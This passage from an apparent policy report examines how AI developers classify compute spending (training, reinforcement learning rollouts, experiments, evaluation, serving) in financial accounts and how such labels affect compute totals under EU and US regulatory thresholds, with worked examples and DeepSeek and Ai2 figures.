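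The finance team has to decide who bears the extra cost. It could charge the expensive hours to serving, because customer demand made them necessary, or charge every team the same average price. Under the second method, heavy customer demand would raise the cost of a training run even if the run used the same chips for the same number of hours. Dollar figures for a quarter like this are a poor guide to accelerator-hours unless the company discloses which method it used.

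### Comparing press estimates with the filing

Readers can also use the prospectus to check earlier outside estimates. Epoch AI estimated Anthropic's 2025 research and development compute at $4.1 billion, based on a press report of the company's spending on model training. It derived $2.7 billion for inference from a reported gross margin of 40% on $4.5 billion of revenue, for a total of $6.8 billion.

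Anthropic reported spending $7.33 billion on compute and infrastructure in 2025, out of $12.65 billion in total operating expenses, according to a Reuters report on its prospectus carried by The Korea Times, *Anthropic's IPO prospectus shows sweeping AI vision, surging costs* (2026). Epoch AI's estimate of total compute spending was therefore only about 7% too low. That is reassuring about the press reports, but it does not confirm the split between Epoch AI's two categories, because moving $1 billion from one to the other would not change the total.

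### OpenAI and SpaceX

OpenAI has not published comparable accounts. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* says that the writer Ed Zitron made OpenAI's audited statement for 2025 public and that the Financial Times verified his reporting. It treats the figures as reported, not filed. The statement shows revenue of $13.07 billion, costs of $34 billion and an operating loss of $20.92 billion. Payments to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest compute supplier, made up about 81% of its cost of revenue and close to half of all its costs.

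Those two shares suggest that OpenAI spread Microsoft's bills over more than one line. Half of $34 billion is $17 billion. If OpenAI had booked all $17 billion as cost of revenue, and that amount was 81% of the line, total cost of revenue would have been about $21 billion, far more than the company earned. Some of the payments were therefore probably for research and development or marketing. An outsider who saw every Microsoft invoice would know how much OpenAI bought, but would still need OpenAI's allocation to know what the purchases were for.

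SpaceX, whose AI division SpaceXAI develops the Grok models, also rents out AI chips. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic has agreed to rent Nvidia chips from SpaceXAI for up to $120.5 billion in a contract that runs into 2029, at about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is available. SpaceX would ordinarily book the cost of running those chips as a cost of revenue, because a customer is paying for them. If Anthropic uses them to train a model, its rent is a research cost. An analyst estimating SpaceX's own training compute from its hardware spending would first have to subtract the share spent on chips it rents out.

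### What a financial audit leaves untested

Final training runs, failed experiments, ablations, the generation of training data and most evaluations done while building a model all count as research and development. US rules require a company to disclose its total research and development expense each year but not to break it down by type of work. Some companies volunteer more. The Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai, for example, reported research compute separately from other research costs, but that figure still combines training with experiments.

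An auditor gives an opinion on whether the accounts are fairly stated in all material respects, meaning they contain no error large enough to influence an investor. For compute, the auditor might match invoices to contracts, recalculate the allocation and check who has permission to change a cost centre. These tests provide evidence that a company paid for the compute it reports and divided the bill consistently between the published lines.

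Company accounts do little to separate training from experiments. In the invented fleet, the $125 million of booked training and the $700 million of research and evaluation add up to $825 million before idle time. If the developer relabelled the entire training run as experiments, the compute report would omit 9e25 FLOP, but the line in the accounts would still be $825 million. Profit would be the same and no investor would be misled, so the auditor would have no reason to examine the label.

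Booking rollouts as serving is different because it moves spending from research and development to cost of revenue, which investors see as separate lines. The $167 million involved is more than 8% of the developer's revenue, and an auditor who sampled the serving account might well ask why so many of its jobs had no customer. But the auditor would be checking whether the hours were a cost of revenue. Once finance had moved them to research and development, the accounts would be correct, but the auditor would still not have checked whether anyone had added the rollouts to the training total.

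Strauss and O'Reilly want the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US market regulator, to require AI companies to publish how many tokens (small pieces of text or other data) their models process for customers, along with the revenue and cost per token. They compare this with the production volumes and average costs that oil and gas companies already have to report. With these figures, outsiders could check whether a company's reported spending on serving customers was plausible for the number of tokens processed, but the figures wouldn't show how it divided its research budget.

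The regulator's staff may also privately ask a company to clarify its accounting policies before its prospectus becomes public, as The National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1* (2026) explains. The publication compares successive drafts to see what changed. The same comparison could show whether a company had changed its description of how it allocates compute. A change would be a reason to ask why, but companies also revise drafts because the business has changed or management prefers different wording.

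### Gross margin and free users

Companies have reasons besides regulatory thresholds to prefer a particular label, and those reasons do not all favor the same one. A company that wants to report a higher gross margin has a reason to move compute spending from cost of revenue to research and development.

This accounting treatment discourages developers from under-reporting training compute by booking rollouts as inference. If idle time is allocated in proportion to hours used, the invented developer has a gross margin of 60%. Moving the rollouts to research and development would reduce its cost of revenue from $804 million to $613 million and raise the margin to 69%. Leaving them under inference keeps the developer below the 1e26 threshold, but its reported margin is nine points lower, which a company about to sell shares might want to avoid. It could instead book the rollouts as experiments,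 which would raise the margin and still keep them out of the training total.

Some analysts think the usual treatment makes AI companies look too profitable. OnlyCFO's *Anthropic's S-1* (2026) points to Anthropic's disclosure that model versions released in the six months to September 2026 brought in over 80% of third-quarter revenue. A traditional software company can sell a product for years after building it, whereas an AI developer may have to keep training new models just to maintain its sales. To show how sensitive the gross margin is to the classification of these costs, the newsletter moves 50% of Anthropic's research and development costs, an arbitrary share, into cost of revenue. This reduces the margin for the first half of 2026 to about 55.5%.

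If accounting practice changed, companies might have to book training as a cost of revenue for models they currently sell, while experiments stayed in research and development. Auditors would then have a reason to check how companies classify training runs. But companies would also have a new reason to label training as an experiment, because moving its cost into research and development would raise their gross margin.

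Companies face a similar choice with the compute used by people who pay nothing. They can count it as a cost of providing the service or as marketing, and counting it as marketing gives a higher gross margin. Anthropic's margin for 2024 was minus 94% counting only paying users and minus 109% counting everyone, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic is betting on an audacious leap* (2025). The projected margins for 2025 were much closer, at 50% and 47% respectively.

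At the upper estimate of $0.64 billion for the first half of 2026, moving the cost of free access between cost of revenue and marketing would change gross margin by about four points. The move would not affect training compute, because both labels describe serving. But an account for free users would be a convenient place for mislabelled training rollouts, because its compute hours cannot be checked against revenue.

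### Spreading costs over several years

Capitalising a cost means recording it as an asset and charging it against profit gradually. A company can capitalise the cost of machines and, under some accounting rules, of developing a product.

Strauss and O'Reilly describe Anthropic's shift from buying cloud services to leasing equipment directly, including $161 billion of five-year leases with the chip company Broadcom. Anthropic recorded cloud services as an expense when the capacity became available, but the cost of leased equipment is spread over time. This changes when the cost appears in the accounts, and finance still has to allocate each year's charge among the three lines. If US rules classify a lease as a finance lease, part of the payments is also recorded as interest, which falls outside all three. A lower compute expense per chip may therefore reflect a different contract, with no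 change in the amount of training.

Capitalising the model itself would affect labels more. US rules generally require companies to expense research and development immediately, with exceptions for some software costs. Under international accounting standards, which many companies outside the United States use, a company must expense research costs but must capitalise development costs once it can show, among other things, that the product is technically feasible and likely to bring in money.

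Under those standards, a company that wanted higher profits this year would have a reason to describe a large run as product development rather than research. This encourages the company to label the final run accurately as training, and an auditor would test the claim because it affects profit. The benefit is limited by the short commercial life of models, since a company that replaces its models every six months would have to record the cost as an expense soon anyway.

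### Tax credits for rented computing

US tax law gives companies a more direct incentive to label compute as research. Section 41 of the Internal Revenue Code offers a credit for spending on qualified research, including the cost of renting computers for it. The work has to involve experimentation to resolve a technical uncertainty. Routine quality testing, research conducted after commercial production begins and research conducted outside the United States do not qualify. The incentive is strongest for developers that rent their compute, since depreciation on a company's own chips earns no credit.

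Under the simplified method in section 41, the credit is 14% of the amount by which a year's qualified spending exceeds half the average for the previous three years. Suppose the invented developer rents its fleet in the United States, already has qualified spending above that threshold, and can show that the rollouts meet the test. Booking the rollouts as research instead of serving would add $167 million of qualified spending and about $23 million to that year's credit, before other tax adjustments. It would also slightly reduce later credits by raising the average used to calculate them.

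Like gross margin, the tax credit therefore gives companies a reason not to label rollouts as inference. It does not require a company to separate final training runs from experiments, and both may qualify. But a final run that follows a settled recipe might look more like production than experimentation, so a tax adviser has some reason to emphasise its experimental aspects. This favours labelling the run as research, as does a wish to report less training.

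Ordinary tax deductions have less influence on the choice of label for work done in the United States. For tax years beginning in 2025 or later, companies can deduct domestic research costs immediately, just as they can deduct the cost of serving customers. They must spread the deduction for foreign research over 15 years, which makes the serving label more attractive for work done abroad. The location of research is harder to determine when a team in California runs its jobs on chips in another country, because the company must decide whether to go by the location of the team or the chips.

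## Reinforcement learning rollouts run on inference hardware

The invented developer booked 83.3 million hours of rollouts as inference, and a real company could do the same by accident. Many developers generate rollouts on separate machines, using the same software that serves customers. The amount of training compute that an inference label can cover depends on the share of reinforcement learning spent generating text. Simple arithmetic gives an estimate of that share, and engineering papers from 2025 and 2026 help to check it.

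### The training loop

Reinforcement learning on a language model repeats four steps:

1. The current model answers a batch of prompts, usually several times each.
2. A scoring process rates the answers, for example by comparing a result with the known solution or by running the model's code against tests.
3. The trainer, the program that changes the weights, compares each answer with the others for the same prompt and makes the better ones more likely.
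4. The trainer sends the new weights to the machines that generate answers, and they start on the next batch.

*INTELLECT-3* (Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues, 2025) describes a run of this kind by the company Prime Intellect. Each batch had 256 prompts with 16 answers each, or 4,096 rollouts. The system discards all 16 attempts at a problem if they all succeed or all fail, because the model can't learn anything from comparing them.

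### Why generation gets its own machines

In the simplest layout, one set of chips alternates between generating answers and training the model on them. Because answers differ in length, most of the chips sit idle until the model finishes the longest one. Adding more chips barely helps, according to *Part II* (2025), a paper on the ROLL Flash system. The model still has to write the longest answer one token at a time.

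Generation and learning also suit different set-ups. *LlamaRL* (2025), a paper from Meta, explains that generation takes up a large part of the run and that memory limits its speed. Meta's engineers moved generation to its own group of chips so that they could use more compact number formats there and divide the model among the chips differently.

With two pools of chips, generation and learning can run at the same time. The generators keep writing with slightly outdated weights while the trainer works on answers they have finished. *Miles v0.1* (2026) describes training software that will not start in this fully asynchronous mode if the two pools share chips. Some systems, including the one in *PipelineRL* (2025), load new weights while the generators are mid-answer, so one version of the model may start an answer and a later version finish it. Prime Intellect's steps took about 1,500 seconds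 with this technique and more than twice as long without it.

Separating generation from training can make reinforcement learning much faster. *Relax* (2026) reports a speedup of up to 2.77 times for AReaL, an earlier system that did this. Meta reports up to 10.7 times for its largest model, though other improvements contributed to that figure and the comparison is with an older type of system. Developers therefore have a strong reason, unrelated to reporting, to use separate pools of chips. The reason is weaker for a small project because, as *PipelineRL* points out, the advantage shrinks when chips are scarce and each has enough work to stay busy.

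The generating pool is, in most respects, a serving system. Prime Intellect's pool consisted of standard servers running vLLM, a program for serving language models, and accepted requests in the same format as OpenAI's public service. The engineers added commands for loading new weights. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar arrangement on AMD chips with SGLang, another serving program. Senghaas and colleagues call the generating machines "inference" nodes, which is accurate in the engineering sense. A finance team that sorted jobs by software or machine name would book these jobs as inference without any intent to deceive.

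The label for rollout generation can depend on how the developer arranges its machines. If generation and learning share chips, a single job probably does both and is labeled training, so the hours spent generating rollouts count toward the training total. If they run on separate chips, the same algorithm produces two jobs, and the generation job looks like serving a model to customers.

The machines that generate rollouts may not belong to the developer. *INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier Prime Intellect model for which volunteers around the world generated the rollouts on their own computers. The company's trusted cluster used those rollouts to update the model. A compute count based only on that cluster's scheduler log would have left out all the compute the volunteers contributed.

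### The arithmetic of generation and learning

Let P be the number of active parameters, the weights the model uses for each token. INTELLECT-3 has 106 billion parameters, of which 12 billion are active. Generating a token takes roughly one multiplication and one addition per active parameter, or 2P FLOP. Training on a token takes about 6P FLOP, with 2P to run the model on the token and 4P to calculate how each weight should change.

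Developers rarely learn from everything they generate. If r is the fraction of generated tokens that they train on, then for each token generated:

generation's share of FLOP = 2P / (2P + 6Pr) = 1 / (1 + 3r)

Suppose the developer trains on one in four generated tokens. Generating four tokens takes 8P FLOP and training on one takes 6P, so generation accounts for 8/14, or 57%, of the total. If the developer trains on every token, each one takes 2P FLOP to generate and 6P to train on, so generation's share falls to 25%.

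Generation takes a larger share of accelerator-hours because it uses the chips less efficiently. At the invented fleet's utilisation of 10% for generating and 40% for learning, the time needed in the one-in-four case is proportional to:

8P / 0.10 = 80P for generation, and 6P / 0.40 = 15P for learning

Generation then takes 80/95, or 84%, of the hours. If the developer trains on every token, the figures are 20P for generation and 15P for training, and generation takes 57% of the hours.

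These approximations leave out the compute used to read the prompt and the extra compute needed for long texts, and they assume that the developer trains on each chosen token once. Some systems also do other calculations. For example, Jaghouar and colleagues had their training cluster recalculate the probability of each token because the serving software's figures were not numerically stable. That adds another 2P to the compute for learning, and would reduce generation's share from 25% to 20% of FLOP if the developer used every token.

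The formula can also be used to check the figures for the invented fleet. Its rollouts used 3e25 FLOP. If one token in four reached training, training on those tokens used 2.25e25 of the 9e25 FLOP that the developer reported, leaving 6.75e25 for pre-training and other fine-tuning. Training on every token would have used all 9e25, leaving nothing for pre-training. The figures therefore make sense only if the developer discarded a good part of what it generated.

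An investigator could use the same relationship to look for missing rollouts. Tokens must exist before a model can learn from them, so learning compute implies a minimum amount of generation. If 2.25e25 FLOP of learning used each token once, and the model generated every token itself, then at least 7.5e24 FLOP of generation must appear under some label. If the developer reports the learning but no generation, it has either left something out or had the generation done elsewhere.

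### How published systems divide their chips

When both pools run continuously, generation's share of the chips is also its share of accelerator-hours. Senghaas and colleagues used 60 eight-chip servers and assigned 44 to generation because that split was the fastest.

*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) studies how results improve as reinforcement learning gets more compute. Its runs used 80 GPUs, with 64 generating rollouts and 16 training the model. The longest run took 100,000 GPU-hours, so about 80,000 went to generation.

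INTELLECT-2's volunteers used many kinds of hardware, so its chip-hours are not comparable. But Jaghouar and colleagues report that generation used about 4.5 times as many FLOP as learning, a figure they later round to four.

| Case | Generation's share of FLOP | Generation's share of accelerator-hours | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every token trained on | 25% | 57% | Formula, with 10% and 40% utilisation |
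| One token in four trained on | 57% | 84% | Formula, with 10% and 40% utilisation |
| INTELLECT-3 | | 73% | 44 of 60 servers |
| Khatri and colleagues' runs | | 80% | 64 of 80 chips |
| INTELLECT-2 | 80% to 82% | | Reported FLOP ratio |

Both chip splits fall between the formula's two cases. If the assumed utilisation is right, Prime Intellect trained on about half of the tokens it generated, and Khatri and colleagues trained on about a third. The splits make the estimate plausible but don't confirm its inputs, because a smaller gap in utilisation combined with more discarded text would produce the same splits.

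The generators' share of chips can also overstate their share of FLOP. If the generators ran at 10% utilisation and the trainers at 40%, generation accounted for about 41% of the FLOP for INTELLECT-3 and 50% in the study by Khatri and colleagues. Labelling the generators as inference would then remove most of the chip-hours from the training total, but half or less of the FLOP.

INTELLECT-2's ratio is much higher than the formula's main case and implies that the developers trained on only about one token in 13. The system kept requesting answers until it had a full batch the model could learn from, and it usually rejected answers from outdated versions of the model. Jaghouar and colleagues expect the ratio to rise as tasks become harder and fewer attempts succeed. But they welcomed the extra generation because it let more volunteers contribute, whereas a company paying for every chip would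 try harder to avoid waste.

All three projects were small compared with those of leading developers, who may divide their chips in different proportions. The papers are better evidence that generation commonly takes most of the chip time than of its exact share at any one company.

Erben and colleagues propose counting rollouts as training compute if they depend on the model's current state. INTELLECT-3's software discarded a rollout if more than eight versions of the model had contributed to it, because old text becomes poor training data for the updated model. Rollouts in systems like this lose much of their value within hours, which is good evidence that they should count as training compute.

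### AlphaGo Zero as an extreme case

Erben and colleagues estimate that the Go-playing program AlphaGo Zero used about 5.4e13 FLOP to generate each move in its practice games and about 1e11 FLOP to train on that move. Generation therefore used about 540 times as much compute as the weight updates, and a count that included only the updates would have missed 99.8% of the compute used to train the program.

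The ratio is so high because the program searched through possible continuations before every move. Running the network on a position takes about a third as much compute as learning from it, so 5.4e13 FLOP is enough for roughly 1,600 runs per move. Most of the positions in the search never became training examples, but they improved the program's choice of move, and it learned from that choice.

A language model usually learns from the text of the rollout itself, so its ratio is much lower. That ratio would rise towards AlphaGo Zero's if developers had their models explore many continuations of an answer and keep one. Erben and colleagues see self-play training beginning to appear in language models. A developer could adopt such a method purely because it works, and the training total would then depend almost entirely on whether generation counts as training.

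### Reinforcement learning's share of total compute

Leaving out rollouts matters only if reinforcement learning is a substantial part of training. Erben and colleagues note that most developers do not publish a breakdown of compute by training phase. The Chinese company DeepSeek is an exception. Khatri and colleagues, citing DeepSeek's paper, report that reinforcement learning for its model R1-Zero took 100,000 GPU-hours, or 3.75% of the compute used for pre-training.

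Epoch AI gives a much higher figure for the same model, at one-fifth of pre-training compute, but 3.75% is more credible. It appears to be a ratio of chip-hours. To do a fifth of the pre-training arithmetic in 3.75% of the chip-hours, the chips would have had to run more than five times as fast as they did in pre-training. Denain and Wu assume 15% to 35% utilisation for pre-training on chips of this type, so reinforcement learning would have needed 80% to 187% utilisation. Since generation normally runs at lower utilisation than pre-training, the share of FLOP may well have been below 3.75%.

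The share has probably grown since then. According to Khatri and colleagues, OpenAI increased its reinforcement learning compute more than tenfold between o1 and o3, and xAI made a similar jump between Grok 3 and Grok 4. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that compute for training models to reason was growing tenfold every three to five months, while pre-training compute was growing four- to fivefold a year. It also estimated that reasoning training could soon make up most of the total. Growth that fast cannot continue for long once reinforcement learning occupies a large part of a company's chips, so the estimate is a poor basis for calculating today's share.

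Under the formula, leaving out rollouts causes a larger error when reinforcement learning takes a larger share of training compute. Suppose one generated token in four reaches training and the developer leaves out all its rollouts. If reinforcement learning uses 3.75% as much FLOP as pre-training, the reported total is about 2% too low. If it uses one-fifth as much, the total is about 10% too low, and if the two are equal, about 29%. The invented fleet is towards the upper end of this range, since its reinforcement learning uses 5.25e25 FLOP and the rest of its training uses 6.75e25. For a model like R1-Zero, mislabelling the rollouts would have changed the total by less than the ordinary uncertainty about utilisation.

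### User traffic that later becomes training data

Answers to customers can count as private synthetic data once a developer trains on them, and the amount of compute at stake depends on how many it uses. Suppose the invented fleet served its customers at 10% utilisation and the developer later trained on 2% of the answers. That is 5.3 million of the 266.7 million serving hours:

5.3 million × 3,600 × 1e15 × 0.10 = 1.9e24 FLOP

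This would add about 2% to the reported 9e25 FLOP. Counting all the serving hours would add 9.6e25 FLOP and more than double the reported total. The better reading of the rule on discarded samples leaves out the other 98% of the answers, because the developer would have generated them for customers anyway. But the guidelines do not include such an exception, and a strict reader might demand that all the answers be counted because the developer searched through them to find the 2% it wanted.

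The developer can calculate the compute used to write the answers it keeps by multiplying the number of copied tokens by 2P, without finding the original jobs. A trillion tokens from a model with 100 billion active parameters take 2e23 FLOP, only 0.2% of the 1e26 threshold. The developer needs to know the dataset's size and which model wrote it, and a lineage record could hold both.

If a developer scores each day's answers by how users react and updates the same model with them that night, the answers work just like rollouts. The test from Erben and colleagues would probably count the compute that generated them as training compute. It probably would not count the compute behind an archive of old conversations that could train any model.

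A developer could also try to hide rollouts by sending training prompts through its public service, where they would mix with customers' requests. But reinforcement learning needs the latest weights, which in Prime Intellect's case changed about every 25 minutes, and few companies would want to serve customers an unfinished model that kept changing. Developers therefore have a practical reason to run rollouts on separate servers, where measurements should more easily distinguish them from customer use.

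### Answers graded by another model

Scoring can also use a lot of compute. *LlamaRL* describes a common method in which up to three other models read each answer. A reward model scores it, a critic predicts the score, and a reference model, usually an earlier copy of the one in training, helps to limit how far the weights drift. Running a reference copy of the same size takes 2P operations per token, as much as writing the answer. A reward model can be much smaller. In Meta's example, the reward model has 8 billion parameters and the main model has 405 billion, so a pass through the reward model takes about 2% as much compute.

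During INTELLECT-3's training, a program first checked mathematical answers against the correct result. The program sometimes rejected correct answers, so a judge model with 7 billion parameters rechecked the ones it marked wrong. Reading a whole answer with this judge would take more than half the FLOP that INTELLECT-3 used to write it. It would take a smaller share of the time, because a model can read many tokens at once but must write them one by one.

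Running grading models during training probably counts as training compute, but the job may have no sign of training in its record. A grading server can run ordinary serving software, and its task is to evaluate answers, so an engineer could honestly label the job as inference or evaluation. If the grading model belongs to another company, the developer receives only a bill, and the supplier correctly records the work as serving a customer.

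Developers may also use a model to measure how difficult problems are before training begins. Prime Intellect had models with 4 billion parameters attempt each of its maths, coding, science and logic problems 8 or 16 times, and used the success rates to remove problems that were too easy. This took nearly 900,000 answers, as many as INTELLECT-3 produced in about 220 steps of reinforcement learning, though the models used had a third as many active parameters. The success rates would be useful even if none of these answers entered the training data. Erben and colleagues would presumably not count this work, since other developers could reuse the ratings. It is less clear whether the Commission's general rule would count it, because choosing better problems helped make the model more capable.

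### Synthetic data made for several models

Generating a token with a model three times the size of the one being trained takes 6P of compute, the same as training on that token. Generating synthetic data with a large model can therefore account for a substantial part of the total. Epoch AI estimates that generating the data for Microsoft's phi-4, which was trained on text from a stronger model, took about 25% of the pre-training compute budget, though it describes this as a relatively extreme case. Epoch AI leaves synthetic data generation out of its training compute estimates, so if a developer's reported total matches one of them, that isn't evidence that the developer counted its synthetic data.

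Before its reinforcement learning, INTELLECT-3 trained on more than 200 billion tokens from public collections, much of it reasoning text that other organisations had generated with a DeepSeek model. The Commission's exemption for public data would cover these collections. Another 1.9 billion tokens came from examples that Prime Intellect had generated for its own training tasks. Prime Intellect would have to count the compute used to generate these examples unless it made them public.

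Sharing private data between models within one company is harder to account for. The company could count all the compute used to generate the data toward every model, divide it among the models, or count it only toward the first model trained on the data. The Commission's guidelines do not mention dividing it, so the full amount should probably count toward each model. The company's totals would then add up to more operations than its chips performed. That is acceptable for a threshold that applies to each model separately, but it would confuse anyone comparing the sum with the size of the company's chip fleet.

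Dividing rollout compute among the models trained on the rollouts would give developers a reason to exaggerate how widely they shared their data. Suppose the hypothetical developer also uses its rollouts to fine-tune three smaller models. If it splits the 3e25 FLOP equally among the four models, the main model's share is 7.5e24, and its total falls from 1.2e26 to 9.75e25. The main model would then be below the 1e26 threshold, even though it had learned from the same rollouts.

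## Training runs booked as experiments or evaluation

The hypothetical developer books 350 million accelerator-hours as research and evaluation, more than five times what it books as training. The example so far assumes that all those hours are permitted exclusions, which is correct only if nothing produced in them went into the released model.

### What experiments and evaluations produce

Developers run experiments to learn how to train a model. *Holistically Evaluating the Environmental Impact of Creating Language Models* (Morrison, Na and colleagues, 2025) describes this work at the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2). Before the final runs of its OLMo models, the team compared starting weights, data mixtures and hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the weights). It also ran scaling studies, in which small models help predict how a large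 one will perform. The 813 development runs, some of which failed, used 680,000 GPU-hours, an average of about 840 each.

Developers evaluate checkpoints, the copies of the weights saved during training, to see whether a run is going well, and they evaluate the finished model before deciding whether to release it.

Experiments and evaluations are both intended to produce knowledge. A job's compute counts as training if weights or data from it reached the released model, but not if people only learned something from it. This test is a shorthand for the Commission's rules on research and evaluation, and it makes most cases easy to decide.

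### How experimental weights enter a product

The most direct way to book training compute as an experiment is to continue a successful experiment. When a team resumes from the experiment's last checkpoint to avoid repeating the work, the compute used to reach that checkpoint becomes part of the product's training.

Teams also train several branches from one starting point and average their weights. For the 32-billion-parameter version of its later model Olmo 3, Ai2 ran the fine-tuning on reasoning examples twice, at different learning rates, and merged the results. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) lists both branches as final runs, at 9,015 and 9,055 GPU-hours. If the engineers had started the second branch only as a comparison and merged it because it turned out well, the correct total for final runs would still be 18,070 GPU-hours.

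The test gives a less satisfying answer when a developer chooses among complete runs. If a developer does ten runs of 2e25 FLOP that differ only in their random starting weights, then releases the best model and deletes the other nine, the test counts 2e25 FLOP and leaves out 1.8e26. Yet the Commission's reason for counting discarded samples of synthetic data seems to apply to the nine deleted models as well. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, would count all ten runs because they regard selection among finished models as part of development. Few companies could afford to repeat their largest pre-training runs like this, but repeated attempts are common in fine-tuning, where each run takes little compute.

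### Evaluation answers that become training data

Coding tests are a convenient source of training data because a program can check each answer. A developer might have a model attempt a million problems 16 times each to measure its skill, then fine-tune the next model on the correct solutions. The test may have been a real evaluation when it ran, even though its outputs later became training data.

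The compute involved is usually small. If each answer is 10,000 tokens long and the model has 100 billion active parameters, generating all 16 million answers takes:

16 million × 10,000 × 2 × 1e11 = 3.2e22 FLOP

That is less than 0.04% of the 9e25 FLOP that the invented developer reported. Reaching even 1e24 FLOP would take five trillion tokens, or 500 million answers of this length. That much text in an evaluation account would be hard to explain as testing. More likely, someone would be using the account for rollouts.

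Evaluation scores can also shape a dataset without becoming part of it. Ai2, like Prime Intellect, used a model's success rates to discard reinforcement learning problems that were too easy. Morrison and colleagues count this filtering as data generation, a separate category that also includes writing fine-tuning examples. Work in this category used about 4.9 million hours on AMD chips. They count these hours separately from both final runs and development because an hour on those chips is not comparable with an hour on an H100.

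The test's wording does not settle whether this kind of filtering counts. A sensible reading is that a score is data if a program uses it to select training examples, and knowledge if a person reads it and decides what to try next. The Commission's exclusion for research supports this reading because it depends on people doing the learning.

### A research run promoted after two months

The invented developer's research team wants to know whether a new model design still works at large scale. On 1 January it starts a run on 10,000 accelerators that lasts 58 days, or 13.9 million accelerator-hours, at 40% utilisation:

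13.9 million × 3,600 × 1e15 × 0.40 = 2e25 FLOP

The run costs about $28 million and takes up 4% of the hours booked as research and evaluation. Two months after it ends, a product team uses the final checkpoint as the basis for a second, smaller model, separate from the one in the earlier examples. Further post-training adds 3e24 FLOP.

| Date | Event | Second model's training compute |
|---|---|---|
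| 1 January | The run starts under a research account | none |
| 27 February | The run ends | none |
| 28 April | The product team adopts the checkpoint | 2e25 FLOP |
| 15 June | Post-training ends | 2.3e25 FLOP |

A correct adjustment adds a new record without changing the old ones. The scheduler log keeps the research account, because the job ran under that label. A new entry dated 28 April identifies the run, the checkpoint and the person who approved its use, and transfers 2e25 FLOP to the second model's total. Overwriting the original label would destroy the developer's best evidence that the run began as research.

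The amount of compute to transfer to the training total depends on which checkpoint the product uses. If the model got worse towards the end of a 2e25 FLOP run and the product team took the weights saved 80% of the way through, 1.6e25 FLOP counts. The remaining 4e24 FLOP doesn't, because the researchers only learned from it when to stop. If the run started from older weights, the compute used to train those counts too.

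Either amount is above the EU's threshold of 1e25 FLOP. Developers must notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that they will meet it. If the two weeks start with the product team's decision, the deadline is 12 May.

A stricter reader would start counting before January, because the guidelines ask developers to estimate a model's compute before its large pre-training run begins, and this developer already planned to use 2e25 FLOP. The developer could reply that the AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. That defence is plausible if its planning documents mention no product. But the European Commission describes the large pre-training run as the foundational one, which may follow "smaller experimental training runs", and 58 days on 10,000 chips looks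 much more like the foundational run.

The finance department has no reason to notice the promotion, since the run belongs under research and development both before and after it. Someone else has to trigger the adjustment. A release checklist could prompt this by including fields for the model's starting checkpoint and training datasets.

Developers often don't know which experiments will succeed, so it is ordinary for one to decide late to release an experimental model. If every major release began as a "research" run, the developer would find it harder to claim surprise. Booking runs as research could also affect the compute total for the developer's main model. If that model had started from the January run's checkpoint and then used the 9e25 FLOP booked as training, its total would be 1.1e26 FLOP, above the American states' threshold even without counting the rollouts.

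### DeepSeek's published costs

In December 2024 the Chinese developer DeepSeek estimated in its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) that training its V3 model cost $5.576 million. It multiplied the GPU-hours used by an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU-hour. DeepSeek said the figure covered only the official training run and excluded earlier research and ablation experiments. It later gave the same kind of figures for its reasoning model R1 in a revised version of *DeepSeek-R1* (2025).

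| Work | H800 GPU-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| V3: pre-training | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| V3: training on longer texts | 119,000 | $238,000 |
| V3: post-training | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1-Zero: reinforcement learning | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| R1: creating fine-tuning data | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1: training | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| All of the above | 2,935,000 | $5,870,000 |

Critics contrasted the V3 figure with the size of DeepSeek's operation. *DeepSeek Debates*, by the chip-industry research firm SemiAnalysis, estimates that the company's servers cost about $1.6 billion to buy and another $944 million to operate. But DeepSeek shares those servers with High-Flyer, a hedge fund, and the two use them for trading, inference, training and research. Both figures could be correct, because the estimate covers the whole fleet and DeepSeek's figure covers only V3's final training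 run.

Others doubted the reported GPU-hours, but Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek-R1* calls them "if anything high" for a model of this design and puts the pre-training at about 3e24 FLOP. The hardware formula supports this. V3 has 37 billion active parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives 3.3e24 FLOP before rounding. Over 2.664 million GPU-hours, each chip averaged about 3.4e14 FLOP per second. SemiAnalysis notes that the H800 has the same computational power as the H100, so the chips ran at roughly 34% of their 16-bit peak, or 17% of their 8-bit peak. Both peaks are relevant because DeepSeek used 8-bit numbers for part of the work. Neither rate suggests that hours are missing from the final run, but the calculation cannot detect compute that DeepSeek spent on earlier experiments.

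Casper and colleagues object because V3's reported cost did not include training its teacher, a model in the R1 series from which V3 learned some of its reasoning. They conclude that the true cost was much greater than $6 million. DeepSeek published the R1 figures only later, and they weaken the argument about the teacher, since all the R1 work in the table adds 5% to V3's hours. The comparison isn't exact, because DeepSeek identifies the teacher only as one of the R1 series and the table may describe a different version. R1 was also built on V3's base model, so adding the teacher's full training cost to V3's would count the base twice.

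DeepSeek included R1-Zero's 101,000 hours in the cost of R1, although R1's fine-tuning started again from V3's base model and not from R1-Zero's weights. Under the Commission's exclusion for parent models, DeepSeek could probably have omitted those hours even if R1-Zero had generated some of R1's training data.

The compute used for experiments is still the main unknown. DeepSeek says it prepared for R1 by testing a 30-billion-parameter model on older Nvidia A100 chips, but doesn't give the hours used. According to CTV News' *China's DeepSeek says its hit AI model cost just US$294,000 to train*, this was the first time the company had acknowledged owning A100s. Exclusions are easily lost in headlines like this one, where the $294,000 covers only the R1 work. The base model cost about $6 million more, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*.

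DeepSeek said what it had left out of its $5.576 million figure for V3, and no compute rule required it to include more, so its treatment of V3 is not reclassification. Readers who took the figure as the cost of developing V3 from scratch misread it.

### Ai2's development hours

Unlike DeepSeek, Ai2 has published the GPU-hours it spent on development. Morrison and colleagues report that Olmo 3, a family of models with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters, took 1.49 million GPU-hours for final runs and 6.85 million for development.

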